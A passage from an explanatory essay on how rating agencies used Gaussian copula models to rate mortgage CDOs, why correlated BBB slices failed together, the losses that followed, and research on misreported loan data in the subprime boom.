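An analyst began with a list of the bonds in the CDO and their existing ratings. A table converted each rating into a default probability, such as the 3.74 percent over ten years that Fitch used for BBB. The analyst also needed a correlation for each pair of bonds and a recovery rate, which is the share of a bond's value that investors get back after a default. A computer then simulated the CDO's future many times.

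In each run, the program drew a random number for every bond from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The numbers were correlated, so if one bond's number was low, the others tended to be low too. A bond defaulted if its number fell below a threshold, which was set so that the bond would default as often as its rating implied. The program subtracted recoveries, added up the losses and charged them to the CDO's tranches from the bottom up. The share of runs in which a tranche lost money was its estimated default probability. A tranche that lost money in 190 of 100,000 runs would match Fitch's figure of 0.19 percent for AAA.

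Statisticians call this method a Gaussian copula. "Gaussian" is another word for normal, and a copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint distribution. Coval and colleagues note that all three agencies used some version of it in their CDO software.

The agencies took the ratings of the underlying bonds as given when they rated CDOs. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009), a Harvard undergraduate thesis that drew on data from 735 CDOs, quotes the analyst Mark Adelson, who wrote that once CDOs arrived, the agencies used their own earlier ratings as inputs and "had to eat their own cooking". If an agency had been too generous to BBB mortgage bonds in general, the program repeated that mistake for every BBB bond in the CDO. If only another agency had rated a bond, analysts often lowered that rating by one step, a practice known as notching, instead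 of studying the bond themselves.

CDO analysts usually didn't look at the mortgages either. Frank Raiter, former head of S&P's mortgage ratings, told Congress in 2008 that his colleagues often wanted estimates for CDOs without essential credit information. In testimony that Barnett-Hart quotes, he said the manager in charge of CDO ratings had written that "any request for loan level tapes is TOTALLY UNREASONABLE".

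Even the standard for AAA was looser for CDOs than for other asset-backed bonds. In tables published in December 2005, S&P allowed a AAA CDO tranche a default probability of 0.285 percent, but gave a seven-year asset-backed bond rated AA+ a default probability of only 0.168 percent. Adelson pointed out that, by these figures, repackaging that one AA+ bond as a CDO should earn it a AAA rating.

### The default rate in a bad economy

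For a very large pool of identical bonds, a formula can replace the simulation. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek derived it between 1987 and 1991, according to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, a history based partly on interviews with the people who built these models. Each bond's random number has two parts, one that reflects the economy and is the same for every bond, and one that reflects the bond's own luck. Once the state of the economy is known, only luck separates one bond from another, and in a large pool the luck averages out. The share of bonds that default is then

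default rate = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √r × m) ÷ √(1 − r)].

Here p is each bond's default probability, averaged over all possible states of the economy, and m is the actual state of the economy, measured in standard deviations from its average, with negative values for bad times. The correlation between the random numbers of any two bonds is r. N(x) is the probability that a normal variable with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below x, and N⁻¹ converts that probability back into x.

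Suppose p is 5 percent, so N⁻¹(p) is −1.645. An economy so bad that it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worse has an m of −3.09. If r is 0.2, then √r is 0.447 and √(1 − r) is 0.894, which gives

default rate = N[(−1.645 + 0.447 × 3.09) ÷ 0.894] = N(−0.294) = 38 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations and for milder conditions.

| Correlation r | Default rate in an average economy | One-in-100 default rate | One-in-1,000 default rate |
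|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 41% | 66% |

The overall default probability is 5 percent in every row, but the correlation determines how bad the worst outcomes are, and so how much credit support a AAA tranche needs. The correlation is also hard to estimate from ordinary years. The pool with a correlation of 0.4 is the most dangerous in the table, but it looks the safest in an average economy because it has the fewest defaults.

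The correlation r describes random numbers that nobody can observe, whereas the default correlation in the earlier two-bond example describes the defaults themselves. *Correlation breakdown, copula credit default models and arbitrage* (Tzani and Polychronakos, 2009) explains the difference and how to convert one into the other. The default correlation can be much smaller than r. For two bonds that each have a 5 percent chance of default, an r of 0.2 means that both default 0.52 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent if they were independent. That is a default correlation of about 0.06. An r of 0.05 corresponds to a default correlation of about 0.01, and an r of 0.4 to about 0.15.

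### How small errors grow when bonds are repackaged

Coval and colleagues used a simplified version of the agencies' model to measure how much a wrong input matters. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and its holders recovered half its face value in a default. Defaults were correlated within each pool but not between pools.

Coval and colleagues divided each of 40 pools into a junior tranche that absorbed losses up to 6 percent, a middle tranche that absorbed losses from 6 to 12 percent, and a senior tranche that absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it at the same points. In a mortgage CDO, the original pools would be RMBS, and the new pool's tranches would be the securities the CDO sold.

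At first, the middle tranches of the original pools had a 2.07 percent chance of losing money, just low enough for the lowest investment-grade rating. When these tranches were repackaged, 94 percent of the money in them received a AAA rating. Coval and colleagues then changed one input at a time and rated the tranches again.

| Input changed | Senior tranche, original pools | Middle tranche, second round | Senior tranche, second round |
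|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% default probability) | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability of 7.5% | AAA | Edge of investment grade | AAA |
| Default probability of 10% | A range | Below the rating scale | AAA |
| Default probability of 12.5% | BBB range | Below the rating scale | B range |
| Correlation doubled | A range | B range | AAA |
| Correlation tripled | BBB range | C | AAA |

Raising the bonds' default probability from 5 to 7.5 percent left their own rating in the BB range but took the second-round middle tranche from AAA to the edge of investment grade. At 10 percent, that tranche lost half of its expected payoff, while the senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01 percent of theirs. The second-round senior tranche kept its AAA rating at 10 percent, so an analyst who tested it by doubling the default probability would have found nothing wrong. At 12.5 percent, it fell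 into the B range.

AAA tranches of repackaged mortgage bonds fail abruptly because they are backed entirely by bonds that lose almost nothing until losses in the original mortgage pools reach a certain level. Below that level, the AAA tranches look extremely safe. Once losses reach it, many of the underlying bonds fail in quick succession.

Coval and colleagues' simulation is an illustration that they did not fit to any particular market. It also started from a low correlation. They call their correlation 0.20, but their results match an r of only about 0.04 in Vasicek's formula. Their 0.20 therefore seems to be the weight on the economy, which is the square root of r.

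The AAA ratings depended even more on the assumption that the pools were independent of one another. If the same economy affected all 40 pools and nothing else changed, the second-round middle tranche would have about a 1.6 percent chance of losing money within five years, instead of almost none. That is roughly the risk of a BBB+ bond by Fitch's figures. The tranche would not deserve AAA even if the inputs for the individual bonds were all correct.

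### Why the BBB bonds failed together

Losses on different mortgage pools were far from independent, and the BBB slices were thin, which made matters worse. If a slice absorbs losses between 2 and 5 percent of its pool, after excess spread has covered what it can, then a 3 percent pool loss takes a third of the slice's value and a 5 percent loss takes all of it. The loss forecast for subprime loans from late 2005 was 22 percent, more than four times the loss needed to wipe out the slice.

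Buying slices from many regions would not have helped. If pools in ten regions lost between 8 and 36 percent, the losses would vary widely for an owner of the whole pools, but all ten BBB slices would be worthless. A slice could keep some of its value only if losses in its region stayed below 5 percent.

In mild years, BBB slices from different deals can perform quite differently. If one pool loses 1.5 percent and another loses 4 percent, the first pool's slice is untouched and the second pool's slice loses two-thirds of its value. An analyst who studied such years would have found that these bonds often failed separately. That finding could be accurate and still be useless for a national crash, when the correlation between the bonds comes close to 1.

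The typical subprime deal already contained loans from around the country. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, points out that the agencies gave better ratings to geographically diverse mortgage pools. Lenders also securitized most loans soon after making them, so the loans in a deal were about the same age. Each deal was therefore a similar sample of the same national market, and a CDO gained little diversification by buying from a hundred of them. A CDO that bought from both Citigroup and Lehman would have spread its risk if Citigroup's deals had held mainly loans from the Northeast and Lehman's mainly loans from California.

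On average, subprime BBB bonds were worthless once pool losses reached 8 percent, according to Cordell and colleagues. They cite consensus forecasts of 3 to 5 percent from early 2007. Losses of roughly twice the forecast would therefore have made a CDO of BBB bonds worthless, while a AAA subprime tranche would not have lost any money until losses reached five to eight times the forecast. These multiples exclude excess spread, which gave both kinds of bond some extra protection. But 8 percent was the top of Moody's projected range for the 2006 pools in April 2007, when it was still rating new CDOs.

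### How CDOs came to hold the same bonds

The earliest CDOs of asset-backed securities were more diverse, with only 21 percent of their collateral related to mortgages in 1999 and 2000. The rest included bonds backed by aircraft leases, loans to franchise businesses, and loans on factory-built homes. Many of these assets did badly in the recession of 2000 and 2001. Cordell and colleagues quote a Moody's analyst who wrote that the industry had learned that "diversification just for diversification's sake" was not the most prudent strategy. Managers switched to residential mortgages, which had performed well. By 2003, mortgage securities and other CDOs made up more than half of the collateral, and by 2006 subprime bonds and tranches of other CDOs dominated it.

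Building CDOs from subprime bonds instead of a mix of assets was reasonable if the aim was to avoid bad bonds, but it removed the diversification that had justified the ratings. A CDO of aircraft leases, credit card debts and mortgages could lose one part and keep the others, while a CDO of subprime bonds depended on a single market.

From 2002 until late 2006, CDOs bought about nine-tenths of the BBB subprime bonds issued. When the supply ran short, bankers used credit default swaps, which let a CDO take on the risk of a bond it didn't own, so several CDOs could be exposed to the same bond. Cordell and colleagues traced 5,496 BBB subprime bonds that appeared 36,901 times in the CDOs they studied, almost seven times each on average. Bonds originally worth $64 billion became $140 billion of CDO collateral.

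Few outside investors wanted the CDOs' own lower tranches, so bankers put most of these into other CDOs too. By value, between 58 and 74 percent of the tranches rated BBB to AA ended up in another CDO. A buyer of such a tranche might seem to be spreading risk across several CDOs while owning several claims on the same few thousand mortgage bonds. The agencies rated one deal at a time, so they had little opportunity to see how much this overlap raised the correlations.

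Some CDOs also offered less protection as their collateral grew riskier. Barnett-Hart found that the average credit support of AAA tranches fell from 25 percent in 2002 to less than 15 percent in 2007.

### What correlations did the agencies assume?

Cordell and colleagues describe the agencies' assumed correlations as low but give no figures. They add that after 2002 the agencies changed their methods to give CDOs credit for buying bonds from different dealers, although those dealers were securitizing much the same loans.

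Credit support gives a rough check on what the agencies could have assumed. In CDOs made mostly of BBB bonds, the junior AAA tranche, which takes losses before the senior AAA tranche, had average credit support of 25 percent. The table uses Vasicek's formula, with Fitch's default probabilities for BBB and BB bonds, to estimate the chance that losses would exceed 25 percent within ten years.

| Default probability of each bond | Recovery after default | Correlation r | Chance that losses exceed 25% |
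|---|---|---|---|
| 3.74% (BBB) | 50% | 0.2 | 0.003% |
| 3.74% (BBB) | 50% | 0.4 | 0.24% |
| 3.74% (BBB) | none | 0.2 | 0.42% |
| 3.74% (BBB) | none | 0.4 | 2.3% |
| 13.53% (BB) | 50% | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 13.53% (BB) | none | 0.4 | 18% |

Only the first row meets Fitch's standard of 0.19 percent for AAA. The tranche could keep its AAA rating with r as high as about 0.38 if defaulted bonds recovered half their value, but only up to about 0.16 if they recovered nothing. The agencies' actual inputs varied from bond to bond, so these limits show only which assumptions are compatible with 25 percent credit support.

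A 50 percent recovery rate is plausible for ordinary company debt. Investors in senior unsecured US corporate bonds had historically recovered 40 to 50 percent, according to Coval and colleagues. A company in default usually still has buildings, equipment or customers that are worth something, but a thin mortgage slice has nothing left once losses exceed the range it covers.

The table also suggests that the error in the default probability mattered more than the error in correlation. If BBB bonds had a 3.74 percent chance of default, no value of r could raise the AAA tranche's chance of losing money above about 5 percent, even with no recoveries. That risk is too high for a AAA rating, but the tranche would still be very likely to avoid losses. It could have had a high chance of failure only if the 3.74 percent estimate was also too low.

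Lehman's 2005 forecasts suggest that BBB ratings may have understated the risk of mortgage bond slices failing together. In Lehman's scenarios of flat or falling house prices, a slice covering losses from 2 to 5 percent of the pool would be worthless even if excess spread absorbed six percentage points of the pool's loss. Lehman's probabilities gave such slices about a one-in-five chance of failing together, more than five times the default probability that a BBB rating implied. Its analysts had also warned in April 2005 that new BBB bonds risked downgrades if house price growth merely slowed to 5 percent a year.

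### What the CDOs lost

Cordell and colleagues identified 727 CDOs of asset-backed securities, issued from 1999 to 2007 and originally worth $641 billion. They estimated in 2011 that investors would lose $420 billion, or 65 percent. Average losses on the AAA tranches rose quickly.

| Year of issue | Average loss, senior AAA tranches | Average loss, junior AAA tranches |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 4% | 10% |
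| 2001 | 6% | 9% |
| 2002 | 13% | 20% |
| 2003 | 16% | 44% |
| 2004 | 26% | 71% |
| 2005 | 44% | 83% |
| 2006 | 67% | 94% |
| 2007 | 76% | 93% |

The senior AAA tranches lost an average of 55 percent across all years, and the junior AAA tranches lost 80 percent. More than half of the junior AAA tranches lost everything. Average losses exceeded 90 percent in every lower grade, so the difference between an AA tranche and a BBB tranche hardly mattered.

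Some of these losses were still estimates. By March 2011, investors had lost nearly $300 billion, or 46 percent of the original value. Cordell and colleagues calculated the rest mainly from the estimated market value of the remaining collateral. Mortgage securities were still trading at prices low enough to offer buyers a high return for taking risk, so the forecast losses may be somewhat too high. But even if the remaining collateral had paid in full, the losses would have been many times greater than those on AAA mortgage securities.

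Credit support gives little protection without good collateral, as a comparison with subprime RMBS shows. AAA subprime tranches had average credit support of 23 percent, close to the 25 percent of the junior AAA tranches in CDOs of BBB bonds. The subprime tranches lost 0.4 percent by the end of 2013, according to Ospina and Uhlig. They were backed by thousands of houses that still had some resale value after foreclosure, while the CDO tranches were backed by BBB bonds that became worthless after moderate mortgage losses.

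The older CDOs held fewer subprime bonds but also did far worse than their AAA ratings implied, partly because the recession of 2000 and 2001 damaged their other collateral. Their managers could also replace bonds, usually for up to five years, so a CDO from 2003 may have bought subprime bonds from 2006. The older deals' poor results therefore don't reliably show how a diversified CDO would have performed.

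To separate the causes, Cordell and colleagues compared losses across deals, controlling for differences in collateral, structure and year of issue. Losses were about 1.6 percentage points higher for each additional ten points of subprime collateral, and 3.2 points higher for each additional ten points of CDO tranches. This fits the simulation, in which errors grow with each round of repackaging. But the year of issue mattered more than either. CDOs from 2007 lost 47 percentage points more than otherwise similar CDOs from 1999 and 2000, probably because the mortgages behind them were worse and house prices had peaked.

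### Did David Li's formula cause the disaster?

After the crash, some writers blamed the Gaussian copula itself. The best-known criticism was Salmon's (2009) *Wired* article, *Recipe for Disaster*. He wrote that a formula by the mathematician David X. Li would be remembered as instrumental in causing the losses. He said it made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. A reprint, Wired's *The formula that killed Wall Street*, adds that banks, rating agencies and regulators all adopted Li's method.

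The idea was older than Li's work. Vasicek developed his version while working on a plan to let banks swap some of their loans for shares in a larger pool. He had almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together, so he chose the most familiar probability distribution, the normal distribution. His work circulated privately. In 1997 J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, a system for measuring the risk of a loan portfolio, which also used the normal distribution but simulated the results by computer. MacKenzie and Spears point out that people recognized these models as Gaussian copulas only after Li had introduced the term to the field.

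Li, who had trained as an actuary, borrowed the copula from research on life insurance. Actuaries knew that people are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse. One study that used copulas found that accounting for this effect reduced the value of an annuity covering both spouses by about 5 percent. Li saw that a company's default, like a death, can be described by the time until it happens. In papers from 1999 and 2000, he used a copula to model when companies would default, whereas Vasicek and CreditMetrics had modeled only whether they would default within a fixed period.

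That improvement mattered to banks, which had to adjust their hedges every day, but much less to the rating agencies, which usually analysed a CDO once. S&P's first simulation model, released in November 2001, ran 100,000 scenarios on a personal computer in about two and a half minutes. S&P did not adopt Li's approach until December 2005. Fitch kept a one-year model that it ran again for each later year, and Moody's seems to have kept a single-period model as well. Without Li's papers, the agencies would probably have rated most CDOs in much the same way. This is a stronger defence of Li than of the Gaussian copula, which the older models also used.

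Specialists in quantitative finance have replied that they knew the model's weaknesses. In *Credit Models and the Crisis* (2009), Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti point to warnings they published in 2006 and to a London conference that year called "Life after Copulas". They complained, among other things, that correlation was oversimplified. A pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairs, each with its own correlation, but traders usually assumed that all the correlations were equal and chose whichever value reproduced the market price of a tranche. Different tranches of the same pool required different values, which makes no sense if the correlation is a property of the pool.

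In *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report similar doubts from interviews they conducted before the crisis. Five of the eight modellers they interviewed then gave an opinion of the copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. One of the four called it "fundamentally flawed". The fifth came closest to defending it but said that it tended to underestimate extreme events.

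Banks kept using the copula partly for organizational reasons, which applied even to modellers who thought it was wrong. Traders could receive credit for a deal's expected profit on the day they made the deal, but only if the bank's accountants accepted the model behind the figure. Risk managers used their own models to check traders' hedges, so a trader who used a different model could appear to be taking dangerous risks. A shared model also let firms discuss prices with one another.

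These replies show that modellers were not simply naive, but they are less convincing as a defence of how the industry used the model, because knowing about a flaw does not excuse relying on the model anyway. Most of the published criticism concerned CDOs of company debt, which had market prices to compare with the model. The mismatch in correlations between tranches was a different problem from the one that ruined mortgage CDOs, which was that their BBB slices would all fail in the same crash. The organizational pressures explain the behaviour of bank traders better than that of rating agency analysts. MacKenzie and Spears themselves conclude that the crisis involved simpler uses of the copula than those they had studied at the banks.

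A different formula might have helped somewhat, because some copulas give more weight to joint disasters than the Gaussian one does and would have required more credit support at the same correlation. But Tzani and Polychronakos prove that every copula gives the same result when the correlation reaches 100 percent, because all the random numbers are then the same number. For slices that almost always fail together in a crash, a realistic correlation would have mattered more than a more sophisticated formula.

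The Gaussian copula could also have produced a warning with different inputs. With a default probability of 20 percent, a correlation of 0.9 and no recoveries, Vasicek's formula gives the AAA tranche with 25 percent credit support about a one-in-four chance of losing money, far too high for a AAA rating. The strongest remaining objection to the model is that it let analysts express their ignorance about a housing crash as a single correlation that looked precise, even though they had little data to estimate it.

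The agencies did not always follow their own models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang's study of 916 CDOs, found that the direct output of one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received.

Brigo and colleagues argue that the problem with mortgage CDOs lay more in the data than in the models. Investors often valued these CDOs with very crude assumptions, such as a single default rate for the whole pool, and sometimes could not tell what the pool contained. In one mortgage deal they examined, the documents listed more than 2 percent of the properties as of unknown type. Brigo and colleagues are modellers, so they had an interest in shifting the blame away from models. Accurate data would have improved the estimates of default, but it would not have corrected the assumption that BBB slices of similar mortgage pools were largely separate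 risks.

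## Were the loan data fed into the models true?

Many of the loan records were false. Researchers who checked them against outside sources found errors that made the borrower look safer in at least 7 percent of loans. Counting inflated appraisals raises the share to nearly half. These errors explain only a minority of the losses. The models also misjudged loans with accurate records, because lenders had changed how they chose borrowers.

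### What the records contained

The table lists five of the main facts that the rating models used to judge a loan.

| Field | What it was supposed to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | How reliably the borrower had paid past debts | A borrower could raise it by joining the credit card account of someone with a better record |
| Loan-to-value ratio | How much of the house the borrower really owned | An inflated appraisal made the loan look smaller relative to the house |
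| Second mortgage | The total debt on the house | The lender or the bank could leave it out |
| Occupancy | Whether the borrower lived in the house | A landlord or speculator could claim to live there |
| Documentation | Whether anyone had checked the borrower's income | The label could be correct while the stated income was false |

Suppose a couple buys a house for $200,000 with a first mortgage of $160,000 and a second of $40,000. If the record omits the second mortgage, they seem to have 20 percent equity in the house but have none. Even a small fall in prices will leave them owing more than the house is worth. If the appraiser also overstated the value by 10 percent, the first mortgage alone is 88 percent of the house's true value, not the 80 percent on record.

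Fully documented loans could still contain false figures. Herndon (2017), in *Liar's Loans, Mortgage Fraud, and the Great Recession*, retells an account of one branch of the subprime lender Ameriquest, where employees called the break room the "Art Room" because it held the tools for faking documents. They would cut the name from a tax form showing a low income and glue it onto one showing a high income.

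In July 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that its examinations of the rating agencies had found shortcomings in the rating process at every firm. The examiners reported that the agencies relied on the loan data the banks sent them and did not verify it, because they considered that the job of others. The agencies also did not require proof that anyone else had verified it.

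The banks that assembled the deals hired outside firms to inspect loans, but these firms typically reviewed only 3 to 10 percent of a pool. In one sample that came up in a congressional inquiry, 28 percent of the loans failed to meet the lender's credit standards or the law, according to *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (Strauss 2016), a digest of research for the CFA Institute. Suppose a bank checks 50 loans out of 1,000 and removes the 14 that fail. If the sample was random, about 266 similar loans remain among the 950 that nobody checked. The true number could be lower, since reviewers may have picked loans that already looked suspicious. The banks also replaced only some of the bad loans they found and let others into the pool.

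### Checking the records against outside sources

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared the records investors received with a credit bureau's records of the same borrowers. They counted a loan as misreported if the bureau showed a second mortgage that the investors' record left out. They also checked whether borrowers listed as residents lived at the address. They found false information about the borrower's equity, the part of the house's value not covered by debt, in 7 to 14 percent of loans. These loans defaulted at a rate 70 percent higher than similar loans with accurate records. The problem appeared in securities sold by every reputable bank and lender in the study.

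Griffin and Maturana (2016) reported a much higher figure, finding at least one sign of misreporting in about 48 percent of loans. These loans were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent. They matched 3.1 million first mortgages made between 2002 and 2007 to county property records and to house values estimated by a computer model.

They counted a second mortgage as hidden if the county had recorded it on the same day as the first but the investors' data showed none. They counted a supposed resident as an absentee owner if the county sent the tax bill to a different, non-business address. They generally counted an appraisal as inflated if it was more than 5 percent above the computer model's value.

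| Type of misreporting | Share of loans checked | Increase in the chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden second mortgage | 13.4% | 97% |
| False claim to live in the house | 7.7% | 8% |
| Inflated appraisal | 44.9% | 34% |

The two studies' results differ mainly because only Griffin and Maturana included appraisals. Their results on the other tests are fairly close, although the studies used different data. Both found false occupancy claims in around 7 percent of loans and hidden second mortgages in roughly a tenth.

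The appraisal figure is the least certain of the three, because computer valuations contain errors too. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that appraisals exceeded the computer's value 60 percent of the time and averaged 5 percent above it. If the gaps follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 20 percent. Even unbiased appraisals would then be more than 5 percent above the computer's value about 40 percent of the time. This rough calculation suggests that many of the appraisals Griffin and Maturana counted as inflated may have reflected honest disagreement.

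Better evidence suggests that appraisers aimed for a target value. Kruger and Maturana found that 45 percent of appraisals for home purchases exactly matched the purchase price, and almost none came in below it. An appraiser working independently would sometimes conclude that the buyer had paid too much. Investors can learn almost nothing about whether a price was reasonable from an appraisal that always confirms it.

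### Who supplied the false information

Strauss reports that lenders charged borrowers with hidden second mortgages about the same interest rate as borrowers whose second mortgages appeared in the data, so they had evidently taken the extra debt into account. In two-thirds of these cases, the same lender had made both loans. By contrast, absentee owners who claimed to live in their houses paid lower rates than those who admitted that they didn't, so the lenders had probably been fooled as well.

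Some second mortgages may have been missing from the data because of careless reporting. Yavas and Zhu, in *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, studied both loans that lenders kept and loans they sold. More than 27 percent of the loans kept and 33 percent of those sold had a second mortgage, and the records left out over 40 percent of these second mortgages. A lender gains nothing by deceiving itself about its own loans, so a desire to mislead investors cannot explain all of the omissions.

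The case against the banks is stronger, because they had information they did not pass on. Griffin's (2020) research survey, *Ten Years of Evidence*, describes settlements between the Justice Department and 11 banks. In the agreed statements of facts, banks acknowledged letting loans into pools after reviewers had rejected them, and ignoring their own computer models when these showed appraisals were too high. Griffin counts at least $137 billion in public settlements over mortgage securities. A bank may settle to avoid a trial, so the sum is a poor measure of the amount of fraud, but the statements describe specific conduct.

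The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sued 16 institutions over securities sold to the two companies. All but Nomura and the Royal Bank of Scotland settled. Their case went to trial, and in 2015 Judge Denise Cote ruled against both. Herndon quotes her conclusion: "The magnitude of falsity, conservatively measured, is enormous."

Griffin has a financial interest in this debate. One of his companies has advised the Justice Department and others on mortgage fraud and credit ratings, and another is a party to lawsuits against banks. That interest is a reason to check his interpretation carefully, though other researchers using different data reached similar figures for second mortgages and occupancy.

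### When accurate data stop predicting defaults

A model can also fail when all its data are correct. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied securitized subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006. They argue that the more loans lenders sold, the less reason they had to care about anything investors could not see.

A loan officer learns things that never reach the data file, such as whether the borrower's employer is about to close. Economists call this soft information. A lender will use this information if it plans to keep the loan, because it will bear the loss if the borrower defaults. If it plans to sell the loan, it gets the same price whether or not it gathers soft information, since the buyer sees only the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the other recorded facts.

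Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. Eighty of them have a 5 percent chance of default, and the other 20, who are about to lose their jobs, have a 30 percent chance. A careful lender finds out which are which and lends only to the 80, so the historical data show a default rate of 5 percent for borrowers with that record. Once the lender stops asking, it lends to all 100 and the rate becomes

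0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 30 = 10 percent.

A model fitted to the old loans still predicts 5 percent. Auditing the new loans would not reveal the problem, because their credit scores and other entries are all true.

Rajan and colleagues found signs of this change in the interest rates on loans. Over time, lenders increasingly based rates on the facts they reported to investors, and a loan's rate became a worse predictor of default. The researchers also fitted a default model to loans from years with little securitization. When they applied it to loans from years with a lot of securitization, it predicted too few defaults among the borrowers for whom soft information mattered most.

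A separate 2012 test by An and colleagues suggests how large such an error can be. They fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime loans made in 2003 and used it to predict defaults on subprime loans made in 2006. The model predicted about 60 defaults for every 100 that occurred. Lost soft information may not explain the whole shortfall, which also includes the effects of any increase in false reporting and any other change between 2003 and 2006 that the model missed. Default models have also failed when there was almost no private securitization, so they can fail for other reasons.

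An error of that size would invalidate a AAA rating. In the invented pool used earlier, the true average loss would be 8.3 percent instead of 5 percent, and the chance of losses reaching the senior tranche would rise from 0.1 percent to about 2.2 percent. By Fitch's estimates, that is riskier than an A-rated security.

The best evidence that lenders responded to what investors could see comes from a credit score cutoff. Lenders could sell a loan to investors more easily if the borrower's score was at least 620. A borrower with a score of 621 should be slightly safer than one with 619, but Griffin cites work by Keys and colleagues showing that default rates rose sharply just above the cutoff. Loans there were also worse on measures that one bank knew but did not report to investors, such as whether the borrower was self-employed. Griffin and Maturana found that hidden second mortgages also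 jumped at such cutoffs, so lenders may have both checked borrowers less carefully and misreported information on the same loans.

### What investors could see

Defenders of the market, such as Foote and colleagues, reply that investors knew much of this, since issuers had disclosed the documentation level of every loan. Investors could also buy data on how millions of earlier loans had performed, and use software from a company called Intex to calculate what each tranche would receive at any default rate they chose.

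Disclosure is a good answer to the complaint that investors did not know they were buying risky loans, but a weaker answer to the complaint that the records were false. Investors could see from the label "stated income" that nobody had checked the borrower's income, but they could not see from a loan's record that a second mortgage had been left out. Griffin notes that most prospectuses said that none of the loans exceeded the value of the house, and investors never received the inspection reports that contradicted this.

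Paul Willen, with help from Foote and Gerardi, responded to an early version of the Piskorski paper in the Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013). He repeated that wary buyers pay less, and argued that investors did not need to know how many records were false. Investors predicted defaults from the history of loans labelled as owner-occupied, which already included loans to landlords who had lied about living in the property. As long as the share of these loans stayed the same, the predictions would still be right.

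This is a strong argument, but it depends on the share staying the same. Willen noted that misreporting hardly changed between 2005 and 2007. But the rating models relied on loans from before 2005, so the boom should be compared with the years before it. According to Griffin, the banks' settlements describe misconduct that worsened later in the boom.

Bond prices do not show whether investors had allowed for false records. Kruger and Maturana found that lenders charged higher interest on loans with high appraisals, but the prices of the securities barely reflected the high appraisals. Investors may have been unaware of the problem, as Griffin believes, or they may have assumed that appraisals were inflated everywhere and discounted all deals by the same amount.

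### How much of the losses can misreporting explain?

Willen calculated the effect for an investor who believed every record. In the early version of the Piskorski paper, up to 15 percent of home-purchase loans had some misreporting, and those loans were 1.6 times as likely to default. Defaults would then exceed the forecast by 9 percent:

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.6 = 1.09.

If an investor expected 8 percent of borrowers to default, accounting for misreporting would raise that figure to 8.72 percent. Defaults on subprime loans from 2006 were about 40 percentage points higher than expected, so Willen concluded that misreporting could explain at most 0.72 of those points.

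This understates the effect, because he applied the extra 9 percent only to the forecast for good times, and misreported loans were also more likely to default in the crash. If 48 percent of borrowers defaulted, and that was 1.09 times the rate with accurate records, then misreporting added about 4 percentage points. That is a tenth of the shortfall instead of a fiftieth, but most of the shortfall still had other causes.

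The same method can be applied to the published studies. The last column shows the share of all defaults that would not have happened if the misreported loans had defaulted only as often as other loans.

| Study | Share of loans misreported | Increase in the chance of default | Share of all defaults explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piskorski and colleagues | 7% to 14% | 70% | 5% to 9% |
| Griffin and Maturana | 48% | 51% | 20% |

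The 20 percent estimate is probably too high, because multiplying the two figures treats mildly high appraisals as being as risky as extreme ones. Griffin and Maturana counted appraisals as inflated if they were 5 percent above the computer's valuation, but they used a threshold of 20 percent in their detailed estimates of default risk.

Herndon estimated the losses in dollars and found a higher share. He compared loans with little or no documentation to fully documented loans that looked equally risky in the data, and treated the extra losses as the result of fraud. Loans with little or no documentation accounted for about $345 billion of $500 billion in foreclosure losses from 2007 to 2012. He classed 36 percent of the $345 billion as excess, or $125 billion, which is a quarter of all the losses.

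Two features of Herndon's method tend to raise this estimate. Borrowers who cannot document their income may differ in other ways, such as having less regular work, and investors could see from the documentation label that these loans were different. He also removed lenders accused of fraud from the fully documented group to keep false records out of his comparison. That left the more careful lenders, whose loans may have performed better for reasons unrelated to documentation.

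Neither Piskorski and colleagues nor Griffin and Maturana counted false incomes, which lowers their estimates of misreporting. Griffin cites studies of two banks where borrowers with little documentation overstated their income, by 20 to 25 percent among low earners at one bank and by 7 to 13 percent at the other. Fraud may also have helped inflate house prices by letting people borrow more than they could afford. Griffin reports that prices later fell 32.5 percent in zip codes with a lot of misreporting and 5.4 percent in those with little. But lenders and borrowers may have lied most where prices were already rising fastest, and Griffin acknowledges that most of this research cannot firmly establish cause and effect.

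Direct estimates of the share of defaults or losses caused by misreporting therefore range from 5 to 25 percent, and the higher figures depend on more doubtful reasoning. Most of the losses would have occurred even if every record had been accurate, because so many truthful borrowers also defaulted once house prices fell.

Misreporting could still have mattered for the ratings, since a AAA grade leaves little room for error. If false records raised the hypothetical pool's average loss by 24 percent, as Griffin and Maturana's figures imply, the chance of losses reaching the senior tranche would rise from 0.1 percent to about 0.4 percent. That is too risky for AAA by Fitch's estimates, though far below the failure rates that a housing crash produced.

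### Checks on loan data since the crisis

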